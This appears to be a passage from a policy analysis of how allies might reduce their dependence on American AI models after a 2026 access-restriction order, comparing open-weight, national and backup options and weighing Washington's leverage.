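The French company Mistral is outside that risk, but its models are weaker. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Mistral Large 4 a score of 38 on its index. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that this made it the best model from outside the United States and China, though it was still behind open models from four Chinese companies. It did best on a cyber test. A somewhat weaker model may be good enough for reading insurance claims, but a team that defends a payment system has more reason to want the best model.

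#### Open-weight models

If the insurer runs a model from its own copy of the weights, nobody can switch the model off remotely, and customers' medical details stay inside the company. Running its own copy can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the two Chinese models didn't get as far. Mozilla's September survey, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), found that open models were about four months behind closed ones.

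A customer that runs an open-weight model becomes responsible for its safety. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an evaluation found GLM-5.2 far behind the best American models on safety. The insurer would have to add its own filters, test the model for hidden or biased behavior and find the computers to run it. The best open models are also Chinese, which may rule them out for a defense ministry. Amazon's open-weight Ergo avoids that problem, but Raschka puts it 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Washington could also stop Amazon from exporting the next version.

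#### A national model

A government can pay for its own model, as Switzerland did when a public consortium trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Matching frontier models costs far more. The EU plans "gigafactories", very large computing centers for training and running advanced models, but they will probably need American chips, as Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out. They will also need cheap, reliable energy and a lot of money.

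A national model would therefore replace dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. That would still be an improvement, because a chip already in a data center in Finland keeps working if Washington stops further sales. A national model makes the most sense for work that a state can't risk interrupting, such as defending its military networks, while few insurers need one.

For most companies, the cheapest protection is a tested backup from another supplier and a downloaded model for the work that can't stop.

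### Promises, spending and switching

Governments promising to reduce their dependence are easier to find than customers who left because of the June order. The table separates the two kinds of evidence.

| What happened in 2026 | Promise or action? | Does it show a response to the order? |
|---|---|---|
| President Macron said in June that France would increase funding for its AI industry | Promise | Yes, but it isn't evidence of money spent |
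| The European Commission presented plans in June to strengthen European technology | Plan | No, because distrust of American dominance was already growing |
| The Commission said in July that it was using GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos | Action | No, because OpenAI had offered it in May, and it is American too |
| Mistral released Large 4 in October | Action | Probably not, because such a model takes a long time to plan and train |
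| The use of open models grew quickly over the summer | Action | Unclear |

The last row has the best data. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison favors Fireworks because OpenAI's volume may have grown between March and August. Fireworks' total also includes customers everywhere, so it doesn't show what allied governments or companies did.

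The growth began around the time of the order, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also came out that summer, and Cloutier and colleagues say these models could do much of the coding work that had made Anthropic rich. A bank in Milan might have switched because it feared another order, or because the new model was good and cheap. Separating these explanations would require knowing whether customers outside the United States switched faster than American ones, who lost Fable 5 for the same 18 days but have less to fear from an order aimed at foreigners.

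A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American technology where they could, and he described their attitude to the rest as "We'll build around what we can't." Cohere would benefit from such a shift because it sells models to customers who want an alternative to American ones.

### Leverage and its price

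Some in Washington see the allies' dependence as an advantage. According to Axios, frontier models, chips and data centers are becoming tools of American influence. A government that can grant or withdraw access can ask for something in return. The restrictions didn't stop the EU from joining the supply-chain pact Pax Silica in June, though it may have had other reasons.

Control over access also gives Washington a way to respond if an ally lets a model leak. If every ally had a permanent right to access, Washington couldn't encourage better security by threatening to withdraw access.

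The usual reply is that customers leave a supplier who uses control over access against them. Newsday (2026) reports that Macron warned in Evian that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access like a light. In *‘Making China the elephant in the room’*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, as saying the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States uses AI as a weapon against its allies. Al Majalla compares the dilemma to the one over chips, where a total ban protects the technology for a while but encourages allies to look elsewhere.

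Both sides are partly right, because leverage depends on how much worse the customer's next best option is. In April, a European bank that couldn't get Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 had no comparable alternative. By late November, it could download a model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. The leverage from withholding a particular model therefore fades within months, but a customer who lost access overnight may remember it for years. Washington gains more by keeping the option to withhold models than by using it against friendly countries, especially when its dispute is with the developer.

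How much the United States loses also depends on where the customers go. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told the G7 leaders that democracies should aim to build the second most capable AI as well as the first. If allies moved to Cohere or Mistral, American companies would lose sales, but the alliance would gain a supplier that a single order from Washington couldn't shut down. But the strongest alternatives are now Chinese, so an ally that leaves American models and wants the best of the rest will probably choose a Chinese one.
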